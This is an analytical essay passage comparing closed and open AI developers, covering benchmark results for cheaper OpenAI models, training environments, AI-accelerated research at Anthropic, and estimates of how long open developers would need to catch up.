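OpenAI's cheaper models are a test of whether lowering running costs makes a model worse at long tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index in November 2026, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out about two and a half months earlier.

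The match did not extend to coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind Astra on the Coding Agent Index in September. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, which puts it about five points behind Astra if the index did not change in between. Most of the drop came from a question-answering test about software, where GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often. The lower score is therefore not direct evidence that the model is worse at building software over many hours.

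Two earlier Sol models have undergone longer tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Astra on the Intelligence Index and scored two points lower on the Coding Agent Index.

| Cheaper model | Behind GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index | Behind GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index | Result on longer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Level | 2 points | 32 of 77 terminal projects solved, against Astra's 37; never solved the Zero Energy hacking range, which Astra solved in every completed run |
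| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 point | 2 points | Average place of 3.3 among six models in runs of 12 and 24 hours, against Astra's 2.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Level | About 5 points | – |

Astra did better in all three comparisons on longer work. Its lead was small on the terminal projects and total on Zero Energy, so a tie on the general index was a poor guide to how the models would do on a particular long task.

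OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the "hardest projects" and Sol as the one for "everyday work", which fits these results. But comparing the two models gives little evidence about training compute, because Sol's price reflects what it costs to run, and OpenAI could have spent heavily on its training or distilled it from a larger model. The comparison shows that a leading developer can soon offer much of a flagship's ability at a far lower running cost, but not that a less wealthy developer could reach that level on its own.

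### Whether specialised work favours closed developers

In April 2026, Lambert gave a different reason to expect a lasting gap. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argued that closed developers are spending enormous sums on coding and terminal work while moving into specialised fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Code is abundant on public websites, but training material for these fields is more private. The tasks also require expert knowledge and often depend on specialised software, which makes it harder to build reinforcement learning environments for them. These are practice settings, such as a simulated office, with a way to score what the agent does.

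The best reply, from the same essay, is that leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the companies trailing them, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks people who attribute Chinese models' progress mainly to distillation overlook this trade. If environments become cheap after some months, closed developers' spending delays competitors but doesn't block them permanently.

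Cloutier and colleagues add that the gap now matters less to customers. They argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. This shows that past spending on coding did not keep followers out of the field, though not that open models do those tasks equally well.

Closed developers may have a more durable advantage in their users. Every day, people give agents such as Claude Code and Codex real work and then accept, correct or reject the results. Interconnects describes learning directly from this feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate. Developers trying to catch up can't buy this feedback from a supplier. They can collect their own by running a coding agent, as Moonshot does, but a company with fewer customers gets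 fewer examples and probably fewer difficult ones.

Results since April support parts of both arguments. In July, K3 nearly tied with the leader on AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work. That result was unexpected under Lambert's argument. By December, the best open model had fallen further behind on that test. K3.1 Pro still beat Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA, but that test of professional work is public.

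Funding could also limit open models before any technical barrier does. Interconnects expects Chinese open developers to have trouble raising money, possibly as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If this happens, the gap on long tasks would grow along with the gap in compute. But developers with less money would also have fewer training environments, researchers and experiments, so more training compute alone would not necessarily close the gap on long tasks.

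### AI that speeds up its own developers

AI may also help frontier developers pull ahead by doing part of their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

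*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimated speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on long, messy work could be different.

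This finding counts against the idea that progress at the frontier comes only from larger training runs, but compute may still have played a large part through experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more experimental compute to keep its faster researchers supplied. In one model that the post uses, software progress is proportional to

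(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. On this view, a developer of open models with good AI assistants but little compute for experiments would get only part of the benefit.

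Researchers are only one input to a company's progress, so doubling overall progress takes a much larger speed-up in their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour must speed up four to nine times, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas are used up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models. Developers that are behind can't buy the head start that such models give their owner.

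Suppose an open developer starts five months behind and keeps improving at the old pace while the frontier speeds up. The table shows the resulting lag after one year.

| Frontier's pace, relative to before | Lag after one year, in months | Months the open developer would then need to reach that day's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5.6 | 6 |
| 1.4 times | 7.0 | 10 |
| 2 times | 8.5 | 17 |
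| 2.9 times | 9.6 | 28 |

If the closed developer doubles its pace, the backward-looking lag grows by only three and a half months, but the time needed to catch up more than triples. If the open developer also doubled its pace, the lag would shrink to two and a half months. Open developers use AI in their research. For example, an early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's work on speeding up GPU code. Open developers can also pay for access to publicly available closed models.

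The published lags don't yet show open models falling behind as quickly as the lower rows imply. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than K3 had been. Part of the reason may be that the fastest progress is not public. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear. If closed developers keep more of their best models internal, the capability gap between them and open developers may grow while the lag between released models stays the same.

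### Catching up with a frontier that has stopped

If frontier development stopped, open models that are six months behind would not necessarily catch up in six months. A backward-looking lag measures how long frontier developers took to advance from the open models' current level to the current frontier, and open developers would have to make the same progress at their own speed.

Suppose that closed models have horizons three times as long as open ones. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it triples in about six months. Under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, an open developer would need about 11 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) to triple its horizon. That would take nearly two years if its algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year and its compute stayed constant, or about one year if its compute also tripled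 annually. With constant compute, uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress alone gives a range of eight months to three and a half years.

Even these estimates may not apply after a halt, because frontier developers contributed to the past rate of progress. They paid for experiments whose results others could use, created demand for environments that later became cheap, and released models whose outputs other developers could copy. Anthropic seems to consider such information valuable to its competitors. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

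The effect of a halt would therefore depend on what stopped. If companies paused large training runs but kept selling their existing models and publishing research, followers could keep distilling those models and adopting new methods. They might catch up faster than they could through their own experiments, although copying alone would probably not take them far past the models they copied. If the companies also stopped research and withdrew their models, followers would have to discover more for themselves. In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute lost access to the frontier's algorithms, which eventually raised the gap in horizons from 2.8 to 7.7 times. The example assumes the frontier keeps moving, so we can't use it to estimate a catch-up time, but it shows that a follower's position may depend heavily on what it can copy.

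Open models have reached a fixed level many times, but these cases don't test what happens when the frontier halts, either. DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed the horizon of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about seven months. During those months, OpenAI released o1 and o3, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek could learn from all of them, so the seven months don't show how long it would have taken if the October 2024 Sonnet had been the last frontier model.
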